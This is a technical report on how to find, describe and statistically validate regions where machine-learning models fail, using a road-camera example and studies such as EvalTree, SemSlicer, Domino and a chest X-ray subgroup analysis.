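Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a second model that uses only the 19 numbers to predict whether the first will succeed on a given task. They compared it with an assessor based on word embeddings and another made by fine-tuning a language model on the text of the questions. The table gives the average AUC over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

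| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones, where an overseer most needs help. On new benchmarks, the embeddings did no better than guessing. The demand-based assessor also took only four seconds per model to train, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned one.

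The AUC of 0.75 doesn't directly validate the simple rule of comparing demand with ability, because the assessor was a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and can use the ratings in more complicated ways. The AUC on new benchmarks was only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still solved many tasks at level 5, so the scales need higher levels to locate the limits of newer models. These figures come from the 2025 preprint; the study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

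### When the weakness is in the grading

Each of these methods depends on somebody marking the model's answers, and a fault in the marking can look like a weakness in the model. Zeng and colleagues found an example when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They ranked 64 models at every node, and at one called "facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B.

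At the node whose name suggests that GPT-4 was bad at sensitive conversations, the researchers read the requests and found that many were toxic. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of them, compared with 4.7% across the site. GPT-4 tended to refuse such requests, and voters preferred the models that complied. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters at this node chose it 86.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% across the site. The 86.8% may come from as few as 38 comparisons (33 out of 38), but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

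An overseer who had seen only the description might have moved sensitive conversations from GPT-4 to a model that writes toxic answers.

Automatic graders can be wrong by even more. Using 630 records of attacks on AI agents, Saban compared a language model's verdict on whether an attack had succeeded with what happened when the agent's actions were carried out. The two success rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points. An overseer who reads some of the failed cases should therefore check them, where possible, without relying on the original grader, such as by running the code.

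### Weaknesses of newer models

Most of these papers describe weaknesses in models that few people still use. Even GPT-5.2, the newest model in Huang and colleagues' study, is a year old. Recent benchmarks give some idea of where 2026 models do badly, although the benchmarks' builders chose the categories themselves rather than finding them by searching for failures.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate text through other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 points on widely used languages and 89.9 on a middle group, but 75.4 on African and South American languages with little training text. The next-best model on this last group, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. An overseer can tell in advance whether a translation involves one of these languages. Spot checks might then be enough for Gemini, but the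 overseer would need to check all of Qwen's translations.

On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. Scores for different functional domains ranged from 32.2% to 65.2%. Describing the weakest domain would be accurate but would do little to help an overseer decide which answers to check, because a model that scores 65% at best needs checking in every domain.

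## Checking that the words pick out the cases where the model fails

A description of an error region is only a guess until someone has counted the model's errors among the cases that match it. Those cases are easy to confuse with the group of errors that prompted the description, or with the full set of the model's errors. In the running example, clustering software might return a group of 150 missed pedestrians. A person who looks through the group might write "night and rain", which matches 600 images, 240 of them errors. The model makes 800 errors in total, most of them outside both the group and the matching images. The overseer will act on the 600 images that match the words, so the error rate that matters is the 40% among those images, not the group's 100%.

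### The fidelity test

Plumb and colleagues suggested testing the model on new images that fit the phrase. Done carefully, this takes four steps:

1. Write the description down before looking at any more cases.
2. Gather cases that match it, preferably ones that nobody used to find or word the description.
3. Judge whether each case matches without knowing whether the model got it right.
4. Work out the error rate among all the matching cases, successes included, and compare it with the error rate on ordinary cases gathered in the same way.

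If the road-camera operator collected 200 new images of rainy nights and the model got about 80 of them wrong, that would support the description. If the model got only 20 wrong, the error rate would be 10%, barely above the base error rate of 8%.

The third step is there because most descriptions leave room for judgement. For example, someone who knows that the model failed on an image taken at dusk in a drizzle will be tempted to count the image as a rainy night.

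Some descriptions can't be tested with the data available. Zhang et al. could neither confirm nor reject "cars occluded severely by trees", because too few cars in their data fitted it. An overseer with such a description has to collect more cases or do without it.

### How often people's descriptions are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, applied this kind of test to descriptions that people wrote after looking at clusters. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on the images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They took each method's top four groups for each object and, for comparison, added groups of images drawn at random from the model's errors. This gave 20 groups per method, 60 in all. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and described where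 the model seemed to do badly. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To test a description, the researchers had CLIP rank the images by their similarity to the words, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They judged matches by written criteria. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photo had to show a person, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. The labellers didn't know which method had produced a description or how the model had performed on the images. They found at least 15 matching images, the minimum for a test, for 136 of the 180 descriptions. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical images of the same object.

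| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images in the group that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups looked as coherent as Domino's, but about half the descriptions that students based on them were wrong.

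How well a description fitted its group had almost no relation to whether it was correct. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, the correlation between the two was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. Spotting what the images have in common therefore gives a reader no extra reason to trust the description.

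The readers also disagreed with each other. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. This count was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, and the annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs accepted this way. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several possible descriptions of a group. The team could also test them all.

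The study is small, and it used a ResNet-18, a 2015 design. The model's age probably matters less than usual, since the study is mainly about how people read groups of images. Specialists, such as radiologists looking at X-rays, might do better than students. A more worrying limitation is that the matching images came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched. Some of them could have been the errors that prompted the description, which would make the description look more accurate than it was.

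The 20-point criterion also needs adjusting for other models. It suits this model, which missed between 17% and 42% of the objects, depending on the kind. In the running example, "night and rain" would pass with a gap of 32 points, but "rain" would fail with a gap of 13, although its lift is 2.7. A minimum lift makes more sense when errors are rare.

### Where the matching cases come from

The share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37% when Johnson and colleagues compared the matching images with all images of the object instead of the 100 typical ones. CLIP seems to rank clear, unobstructed views higher. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli pictures. The images that CLIP finds for a description are therefore probably easier than average too, and comparing them with the whole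 class hides part of the drop in accuracy.

In another version, the researchers searched for images that fitted the description better than they fitted the plain name of the object. The share of correct descriptions then rose to 68%. In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the top 80 images from this search matched the description, compared with 48% from the ordinary search. But the model recognised the object in only 30% of the matches from this search, compared with 47% of those from the ordinary one. Domino came first and random errors last whichever search the researchers used, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any of the percentages.

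An overseer can avoid the problem by going through incoming cases in order and keeping every match. This is slow for small regions. Rainy nights make up 6% of the road-camera images, so finding 200 of them would require looking at about 3,300 images. When Zhang et al. built their test collection, annotators spent 1,500 hours, or about 36 hours per description, matching objects in about 12,000 images to 42 descriptions and correcting the outlines.

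### Letting a language model find the matches

Searching for keywords is faster but misses too many relevant texts. In a set of short hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. Searching for six words and phrases, which the researchers chose after reading 30% of those reviews, still found only 65% of them.

The researchers were Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, who built SemSlicer to do this job with language models. The user supplies a dataset and a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer works in three steps:

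1. It turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?", which the user or a language model can then improve.
2. A strong model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments, answers the question for eight sample texts.
3. A smaller, cheaper model receives the question and the eight answered examples, and answers for every text in the dataset. The texts that get a "yes" form the slice.

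The language model never learns how the classifier did on a text, so the slice includes successes as well as errors.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices for which they had an answer key. Its average F1 score for picking out the members of each slice was 71.6% without human help and 75.9% when one of the researchers helped to write and edit the question. With that help, it scored 96.5% for hate-speech examples about trans people but only 10.9% for online comments about men. Errors in the answer key may partly explain the low scores. The researchers read 40 comments that the automatic version had supposedly selected by mistake and argued that 24 of them did belong, including one that referred to Pride without using the word "homosexual".

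Sorting 6,000 comments by one criterion took about 15 minutes and cost between $0.26 and $9.56, with most of the higher figure going to human time. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would have cost $432. Both language models are long out of date, so current ones should sort the comments better and cost less.

SemSlicer was good enough to show where the classifiers had a problem. The classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 true slices, and SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm. SemSlicer was less accurate at measuring how much worse they did. The toxicity classifier was wrong on 17.2% of the true slice of comments about gay people and 12.2% of SemSlicer's version, compared with 6.5% of comments overall.

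### What an imperfect membership test does to the error rate

A simple calculation explains most of this dilution. Suppose a membership test for "night and rain" catches 90% of the 600 matching images and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,400. It flags 540 + 470 = 1,010 images. The model gets 216 of the 540 wrong (40%) and about 28 of the 470 (6%), so the error rate among the flagged images is 244 / 1,010, or 24%, and not 40%. In general:

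error rate among flagged cases = p × region error rate + (1 − p) × error rate elsewhere

Here p is the share of flagged cases that really match, which is only 53% in this example. The test's F1 score of 67% is not far below SemSlicer's average, so the test isn't unusually bad.

| Matching images caught | Other images wrongly flagged | Images flagged | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
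| 100% | 0% | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,070 | 268 | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 1,010 | 244 | 24% |
| 70% | 5% | 890 | 196 | 22% |
| 90% | 1% | 634 | 222 | 35% |

Wrong flags distort the error rate far more than missed images do, because the images that don't match outnumber those that do by almost 16 to 1. Someone tuning a membership test for a small region should therefore work on the wrong flags first. Missed images still reduce error coverage. A test that catches only 70% of the matching images leaves 72 of the region's 240 errors unflagged.

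Which error rate to report depends on its purpose. If the operator will send every flagged image to a person, the relevant rate is 24%, and that person will check 410 more images than the rule requires and find four more errors. To find out whether the description is true, someone can check a random sample of the flagged images by hand and count errors only among those that match the description. That should bring the rate back to about 40%, as long as the missed images are no harder or easier than the rest.

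The wrongly sorted images may well be harder or easier for the model than the others. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studies software that guesses people's demographic group from their names, explains that sorting people into the wrong groups usually shrinks the measured differences between groups, but that systematic errors can shrink or widen them. If the 60 missed images were so dark that the road-camera model failed on all of them, the error rate among the flagged images would fall to 21%. If the 470 wrong flags were dry nights with wet roads, and the model failed on 40% of those too, the error rate among the flagged images would stay at 40%. The rule would then be too narrow, and the membership test would be applying a better one by accident. In SemSlicer's results, the error rate on comments about white people rose from 18.6% for the true slice to 21.9% for SemSlicer's version.

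### Repairing a description with counterexamples

A description that fails the test can often be improved, and the best place to start is with the matching cases that the model got right. Suppose someone had described the road-camera failures as "night". The model gets 2,120 of the 2,500 night images right, and 1,760 of those are dry. Of the 380 errors, 240 are rainy. Anyone who compares the errors with the correct answers will probably notice the rain, and changing the description to "rainy night" excludes 1,760 correct answers but also 140 errors. Errors just outside a description are also useful because they can show that it is too narrow.

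Huang and colleagues also use such successes when a language model writes the description. They suspect that leaving out typical failures makes the description vague or inconsistent, and that leaving out failures from the edge of the group makes it too broad.

People may need help looking for counterexamples. Several students in Johnson and colleagues' study asked to see more images to check their descriptions, but most existing tools retrieve the cases most similar to those that already support a description. Johnson and colleagues propose retrieving cases that contradict the description, which might also counter confirmation bias.

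Reading the matches can also change what someone wants to describe. A researcher who tried SemSlicer on texts about social behaviour first used the criterion "gender" and got many texts that merely contained words like "she". After reading them, the researcher realised that the interesting texts were about power imbalance between men and women, and changed the criterion to "power imbalance". The second set of slices took seven minutes to produce, and the researcher agreed with most of the matches.

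Once someone revises a description to fit a set of counterexamples, those cases can no longer test it. The new wording needs testing on a new set of cases, for the same reason the original did.

### Testing on generated cases

When few real images match a description, software can generate more. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that describes what an image model relies on and then tests the description. It generates images of the same object with and without the described feature. If the description is right, the model should give high scores to the images with the feature and low scores to those without it. If the scores don't differ in this way, SAIA looks for the reason and revises the description. In one case, it first proposed that a model recognised teddy bears by "educational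 settings". The highest-scoring images showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA changed the description to "child interaction".

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models deliberately made to depend on some feature, such as a beach background for birds. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better after each round of revision, and it usually stopped after two to four rounds. They also built ten models that depended on two features. SAIA found both features in four cases out of five when a model needed both at once, but in only one case out of five when either was enough. It probably stopped once the first feature had passed the test, so a description can pass and still leave out a feature the model depends on.

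SAIA also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An operator of road cameras would want to know this, but it isn't yet an error region, because the generated images show only that the detector's score drops when there is no crosswalk. They don't show how often it misses real people on ordinary roads. To measure that, the operator would have to write the description "no crosswalk in view" and count the errors on real images that match it. Li and colleagues also warn that the method depends on the quality of the generated images, which is likely to be worst for rare scenes.

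Chen and colleagues predicted which combinations of tags would cause failures, using validation data that contained no examples of those combinations. When they tested the models on the predicted combinations, performance fell by up to 64.6%. That is the largest drop, so we can't tell from it how often the predictions were right, but it suggests that a description can be useful for cases nobody has seen yet.

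### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Related work on comparing models gives some idea of how many plausible descriptions fail on new cases. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe how two versions of a model differ, based on about 20 pairs of answers. A second language model then receives the description and an answer to a new prompt, without being told which version wrote it, and rates which version the answer fits better. When the researchers compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 descriptions passed this test on one set of prompts, but about half of 50 passed on another.

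Some of the descriptions that passed were weak, with an AUC of only about 0.6. With enough cases, a description that is only slightly better than chance can pass and still be of little use.

Pope and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer, because they had secretly instructed one of two identical models to adopt a persona. Almost every description passed (34.6 of 35 on average), but only about 65% of them named the persona. The others typically described a related, less specific trait, and they separated the two models nearly as well (an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96). Similarly, "night and rain" would pass the fidelity test as a description of an error region even if the real cause were glare. The rule could then start to miss errors if the operator moved the cameras to streets that stay wet long after the rain stops.

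## Checking that a finding is not chance and would come out again

The fidelity test works best on cases that nobody used to find the description, because a search through many slices turns up some high error rates by luck alone. Suppose software searches 1,000 slices of 50 images each, and the model's true error rate is 8% in every slice. The average slice contains four errors. Each slice has a 1.7% chance of containing nine or more, so about 17 slices will have an error rate of at least 18%. If the slices don't overlap, the worst will typically have an error rate of about 22%. The software reports these high-error slices, and someone who looks through the images in one can often find something they have in common. On new images, the error rate in all 17 slices would fall back to about 8%.

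A search also exaggerates real problems. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 slices have a true error rate of 20%. About 14 of them will have nine or more errors, but so will 16 of the 980 ordinary slices, so more than half of the reported slices are false alarms. The 14 real ones will show an average error rate of 23% instead of 20%, because the search missed the six that happened to have fewer errors. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In simulated experiments that pick the best of several options, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias is largest when samples are small, outcomes are noisy and the options are nearly tied. Many searches for error regions fit this description.

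Chance can't explain the model's errors on the "night and rain" images. With a true error rate of 8%, 600 images would contain about 48 errors and very rarely more than 70, but the model made 240. The 40 errors on 400 foggy images could be chance, since a group of that size with an 8% error rate would have at least 40 errors about 9% of the time. Fog may therefore not be a problem at all.

### A separate confirmation set

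The simplest remedy is to search for groups with high error rates in one part of the data and count their errors in another. The luck that made a group look bad in the first part does not affect the second, so the second error rate is not exaggerated. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest this when there are too many possible groups to list. For example, an analyst can fit a tree to one part of the data and test its leaves on the other. *Chiseling* (2025) notes that splitting works with any way of choosing the groups, including a person's hunch or a description written by a language model. However, splitting leaves fewer cases in each part, so more real groups can go unnoticed, according to *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026).

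Some analysts repeat the split many times and average the results, so that one unlucky split matters less. But each split can produce a different rule, and *Chiseling* argues that the average then doesn't describe any one group. This is a problem for an overseer, who needs the error rate of a particular rule.

An overseer can also search all the data and then subtract an estimate of how much chance inflated the finding. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) does this for clinical trials by resampling the data. The correction removes most of the winner's curse, but the remaining bias is about as large as the standard error. New cases are usually easier to get for a model in daily use than for a finished trial, so an overseer will rarely need this correction.

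With AI agents, software can create the new cases. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a failed task and a proposed cause, such as a requirement to save the result in a file. Their software builds at least three new tasks that keep the proposed cause but change the subject, the data or the file format, and runs the same agent on them. They attribute the error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs on at least two thirds of the new tasks, and to the original task if it never recurs.

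This check is sensible but lenient. An agent might make a certain error in a fifth of its attempts at any task, with or without the trigger. If it gets three attempts at each of three new tasks, and one occurrence is enough for a task to count, the error will pass the check almost half the time. Testing the agent on a few similar tasks without the trigger would show whether the trigger matters. The study produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, or about 2.3 failures per description.

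### Testing many descriptions at once

A confirmation set removes the exaggeration, but testing 20 descriptions on it can still let a few false ones pass by luck. Each test produces a p-value, the probability that luck alone would give an excess at least as large as the one observed. If the cutoff is 5% and all 20 descriptions are false, one will pass on average.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.25%, and the chance of even one false pass is then at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with:

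cutoff for the k-th smallest = k × accepted false share / number of tests

With 20 tests and an accepted share of false findings of 10%, the cutoffs are 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the next, 1.5% for the third and so on. The procedure finds the last p-value that is below its cutoff and accepts that description and all those before it. The result also depends on which test produces the p-values. In simulations with 26 groups, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that an alternative to the usual t-test detected more of the real problems, especially when the losses were skewed.

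Both procedures need to know the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when a user keeps asking for more slices. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing in Slice Finder. The software starts with a budget, say 5%, and spends some of it on each test. A significant slice adds to the budget, and a failed test loses what the software spent on it. This limits the marginal false discovery rate:

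expected number of false findings / expected number of findings ≤ starting budget

With a budget of 5%, at most about five in every 100 slices reported over many searches would be false, though any single search could do worse. Slice Finder uses its whole budget on every test. It tests short rules that cover many cases first, on the assumption that most real problems will be among them. If an early test does not find a problem, there may be no budget left to test the narrower rules that follow. On census data, alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the real problems than Bonferroni, but also more false ones. None of the three methods corrects the exaggerated error rate of a slice that passes.

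Cherian and Candès go further and give a bound for every group at once, so an analyst can look at all the results before choosing which groups to report. Their method uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing from the old:

1. Draw a dataset of the same size from the held-out cases, allowing repeats.
2. For each group, measure how far its error rate has moved, with less weight for small groups.
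3. Record the largest movement across all the groups.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and take as t the value that 95% of the recorded movements stay below.

For all but the smallest groups, the bound is then:

lower bound on excess = observed excess − t × standard deviation of the errors / √(case share)

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at the same time. The margin for a region with 1% of the cases is about 2.4 times as wide as for one with 6%. In simulations with a 90% target, all the bounds were correct 81% to 87% of the time with up to 400 cases, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. The guarantee covers only a family of groups that the analyst fixes beforehand, such as every combination of age, sex and race. It doesn't cover a description written after reading the errors, which has to be tested on a confirmation set.

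For warnings, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, since a false warning does less harm than a false assurance that the model works. They applied it to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, limiting the expected share of false warnings to 10%. It flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate more than five points above average. When they looked for groups in which "high risk" labels were less often right, it flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so this may be a single finding.

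| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation set | An error rate without the winner's curse | Fewer cases for the search |
| Bonferroni | A limited chance of any false finding | Misses more real regions |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | A limited expected share of false findings | Needs all the tests in advance |
| Alpha-investing | A limited ratio of expected false findings to expected findings | Results depend on the order of the tests |
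| Simultaneous bounds | All bounds correct together, in large samples | Wide margins for small groups |

EvalTree does not correct for the number of tests, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for it when they set the accuracy threshold. If a tree had 200 nodes with accuracy exactly at the threshold, tests at the 5% level would flag about ten of them as weak by chance. EvalTree's check of each node's parts would remove some of these. A lower threshold would shorten the list further, but nobody would know what share of the remaining nodes had been flagged falsely.

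### How many cases to collect

Suppose a search suggests that the road-camera model gets 20% of low-sun images wrong, and that low-sun images make up 2% of all images. An overseer could test this on 50 new low-sun images, deciding in advance to accept the description if the model gets at least eight wrong. The description would pass 81% of the time if the true error rate is 20%, and would pass by luck 4.4% of the time if the true rate is 8%. To find 50 low-sun images, the overseer would need to collect about 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 new images.

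To test ten descriptions with a Bonferroni correction and the same chance of success, the overseer would need about 90 matching images for this description, or 4,500 images in total. Because the 20% estimate came from a search, the true rate is probably lower. If it is 16%, even a single test takes about 100 matching images, or 5,000 in total, half of the 10,000 held-out images. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) plans its test with the estimate from the training data, which will tend to make the confirmation set too small.

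A finding can pass the test while its error rate remains uncertain. Ten errors in 50 images are compatible with any true rate between about 11% and 33%. Testing on new data removes the bias introduced by the search, but estimates from a small sample are still noisy. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) resampled its data 300 times and found that the measured unusualness of small groups varied at least about as much on test data as on training data.

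### Measuring stability

A repeated search may not find a real region again, because the same errors can be divided in several ways. At least five things can be varied between searches, and the meaning of a different result depends on which one was changed.

| What changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|
| The sample of cases | The finding depends on a few cases |
| The random start of the software | Several groupings fit about equally well |
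| The embedding | The groups reflect what that embedding represents |
| The language model that writes the description | The words depend on the writer |
| The model under study, after retraining | The failure belongs to one version of the model |

Different readers can also describe the same group differently, as Johnson and colleagues found.

The thing to compare is which cases match, since similar words can pick out very different cases. "Night and rain" and "night or rain" differ by one word, but the first matches 600 images and the second 3,400. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity:

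overlap = cases matching both descriptions / cases matching at least one

Here it is 600 / 3,400, or 18%. Suppose another run produced "headlights reflected on a wet road", which matched 640 images, including 540 rainy night images. The two descriptions share almost no words, but their overlap is 540 / 700, or 77%.

*Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) compares groups by Jaccard similarity and by Hamming similarity, which is the share of all cases that two descriptions either both include or both exclude. Hamming similarity is high for small groups even when they don't overlap. In a dataset of 10,000 images, two groups of 200 with none in common still agree on 9,600 images, or 96%. Jaccard similarity tends to be high for large groups. Two random halves of the dataset have a Jaccard similarity of about 33%, compared with 3% for two random sets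 of 600 images, so it helps to report the value expected by chance.

When each run produces a whole set of clusters, it may be unclear which ones to compare. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of cases instead. It takes the pairs that share a group in at least one run and calculates the fraction that share a group in both. It also keeps the number of groups the same in every run so that the scores are comparable. Stability alone doesn't prove quality, because software that ignored the data and always returned "night" would be perfectly stable.

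Another measure is how often exactly the same group is selected again when the data are resampled, which *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) calls the re-selection probability. This measure can be too strict for rules with a numeric limit. In that paper's simulations, the true group had an upper limit of 30 and about 150 members. When the effect was weak, the search typically set the limit at about 36 and selected 202 members on average. Although the rule was wrong, the selected group overlapped with the true group by roughly 74%.

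### How stable the published findings are

There is little evidence on this. Chen and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate methods for finding error regions, and existing measurements each cover only one or two of the five changes.

In the PROBELLM study, Huang and colleagues clustered the same failures under 25 different settings for each of four language models. Among pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, the average pair stayed together under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They call this largely stable, but at 55%, changing the settings separated pairs almost half the time, even with no new data.

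In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) repeated a whole search on random subsets of 5 to 40 problems, three times for each size. Each search listed five causes of a language model's reasoning errors. The average overlap between lists was 59% to 100%, where 67% means that two lists shared four of their five causes. The order of the causes was much less stable. On a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation, agreement averaged between 0 and 0.71, and with 40 problems it was only 0.33 to 0.44. An overseer can therefore put some trust in such a list but very little in which cause comes first. Yang also compared only the names of the causes, not the cases that fit them, so the overlap between cases could be lower.

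*Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies* (2020) ran a rule search 60 times on 12 random splits of clinical data. The full set of rules kept changing, but some rules, or narrower versions of them, kept reappearing. The researchers scored each rule by how often it reappeared, which is a good way to decide which rules to keep.

Chung and colleagues ran Slice Finder on 1/128 of their census data, about 230 records, and compared the slices it found with those from the full dataset. The agreement was 0.88 out of 1, measured by the records the slices covered. But the slice "married" alone covers nearly half of the records, so a sample that recovered only this slice could score well. The score is therefore weak evidence that small slices would be found again.

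The closest evidence on whether a finding holds when the model changes is from *Data-IQ* (2022), which sorts medical records into groups that are easy, ambiguous or hard for a model. When the researchers changed the model's settings, 91% to 95% of records stayed in the same group on three datasets, and 77% did on a fourth. This is encouraging, but a list of hard records does not describe the region where a model fails, and if most records are easy, agreement can be high even when many of the hard ones change group.

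### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues took more of these precautions than most in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026). They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then fitted a simplified version of Domino to 22,263 validation images and used it to sort 22,281 separate test images into 15 groups. Unlike the original Domino, their version doesn't use the correct answers, so it can also sort new patients. They compared each group with all the other test images and applied a Bonferroni correction.

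Accuracy differed significantly from the rest in 11 of the 15 groups. Specificity, the share of healthy hearts that the model classified as healthy, differed in 10. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that it found, differed in 7, and the AUC differed in only one. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 95% for groups defined by recorded attributes such as age or sex.

These differences in accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance, but many of them are not error regions. Only five of the 15 groups had accuracy below the overall 87%, so at least six of the 11 significant differences were in groups where the model did better than it did overall. The share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied between groups, from 8% to 61%. The model found 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of patients without one, so its accuracy is lower in groups where the condition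 is more common.

The worst group, A5, is probably a product of the method. The model answered "enlarged" for nearly every image in it and was right 61% of the time. Judging from the overall figures, about 60% of all its "enlarged" answers were right, so those in A5 were no less reliable than the rest. The software groups images partly by the model's answers, so images in the same group tend to have similar scores. Such images are hard to rank, which by itself would lower the AUC in A5. A separate test set can't remove this effect, because the software sorts the test images in the same way.

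Bissoto and colleagues then looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common in each group. They found none for A6, and only the model's positive answers for A5. Six other groups had a partial description followed by "unknown". Two of these, A4 and A14, were both described as "support devices, unknown", so an overseer could not tell them apart by their descriptions, even though the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The researchers suggest sending patients in unexplained groups to a specialist anyway, but a hospital can do this only if it runs the grouping software on every new image.

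The named groups are less useful than they look. The model found only 10% of enlarged hearts in a group associated with men with a high body mass index (BMI), and the researchers suggest manual review for such patients. But it found 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among all patients with a BMI above 40, about the same as overall. The model could still do worse on men with a high BMI, but somebody would have to count its errors among all such men before adopting manual review for them.

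The groups' names changed with the embedding. None of the 15 groups was associated with lung disease when CLIP was used, but four were with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on medical images and text. A group of older patients also appeared, and the link with BMI disappeared. The model found 17% of the enlarged hearts in this new group but 45% among all patients over 60, so "older patients" is no better a rule for predicting where the model fails.

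Two findings appeared with both embeddings. The group of positive answers had an accuracy of 61% each time, and a group with many pacemakers had 76% and 73%. The researchers compared the groups' attributes and error rates but not which images they contained, so the overlap is unknown. The pacemaker group is more useful to follow up, because a hospital can check whether a patient has a pacemaker. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 test images with pacemaker labels. With so few images, that gain could be due to chance.

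## Measuring how many failures the descriptions leave out

Coverage is the hardest property to test because it also depends on failures that nobody has described, while tests of fidelity and stability start from an existing description. Counting the known errors that a description leaves out is simple. "Night and rain" leaves out 560 of the road-camera model's 800 errors. But the operator can't tell from this count whether the 560 are spread thinly over every kind of image or some of them form another region as bad as night and rain. The count also excludes any failures on kinds of image that aren't among the 10,000.

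### How coverage grows as rules are added

Suppose new images confirm that the model gets 20% of low-sun images wrong. The operator adds "low sun" as a second rule and "fog" as a third, and no image matches more than one rule.

| Rules in use | Images covered | Errors covered | Error coverage | Error rate, all covered images | Error rate, newly added images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 600 | 240 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
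| Plus low sun | 800 | 280 | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Plus fog | 1,200 | 320 | 40% | 26.7% | 10% |
| Plus all other images | 10,000 | 800 | 100% | 8% | 5.5% |

A coverage curve plots these results with the share of images along the bottom and the share of errors up the side. The curve rises to 30% of the errors at 6% of the images, 35% at 8% and 40% at 12%. The slope of each stretch is the lift of the images it adds, which is 5 for night and rain, 2.5 for low sun and 1.25 for fog. Checking images at random would give a straight line with a slope of 1, so the fog rule is barely better than random.

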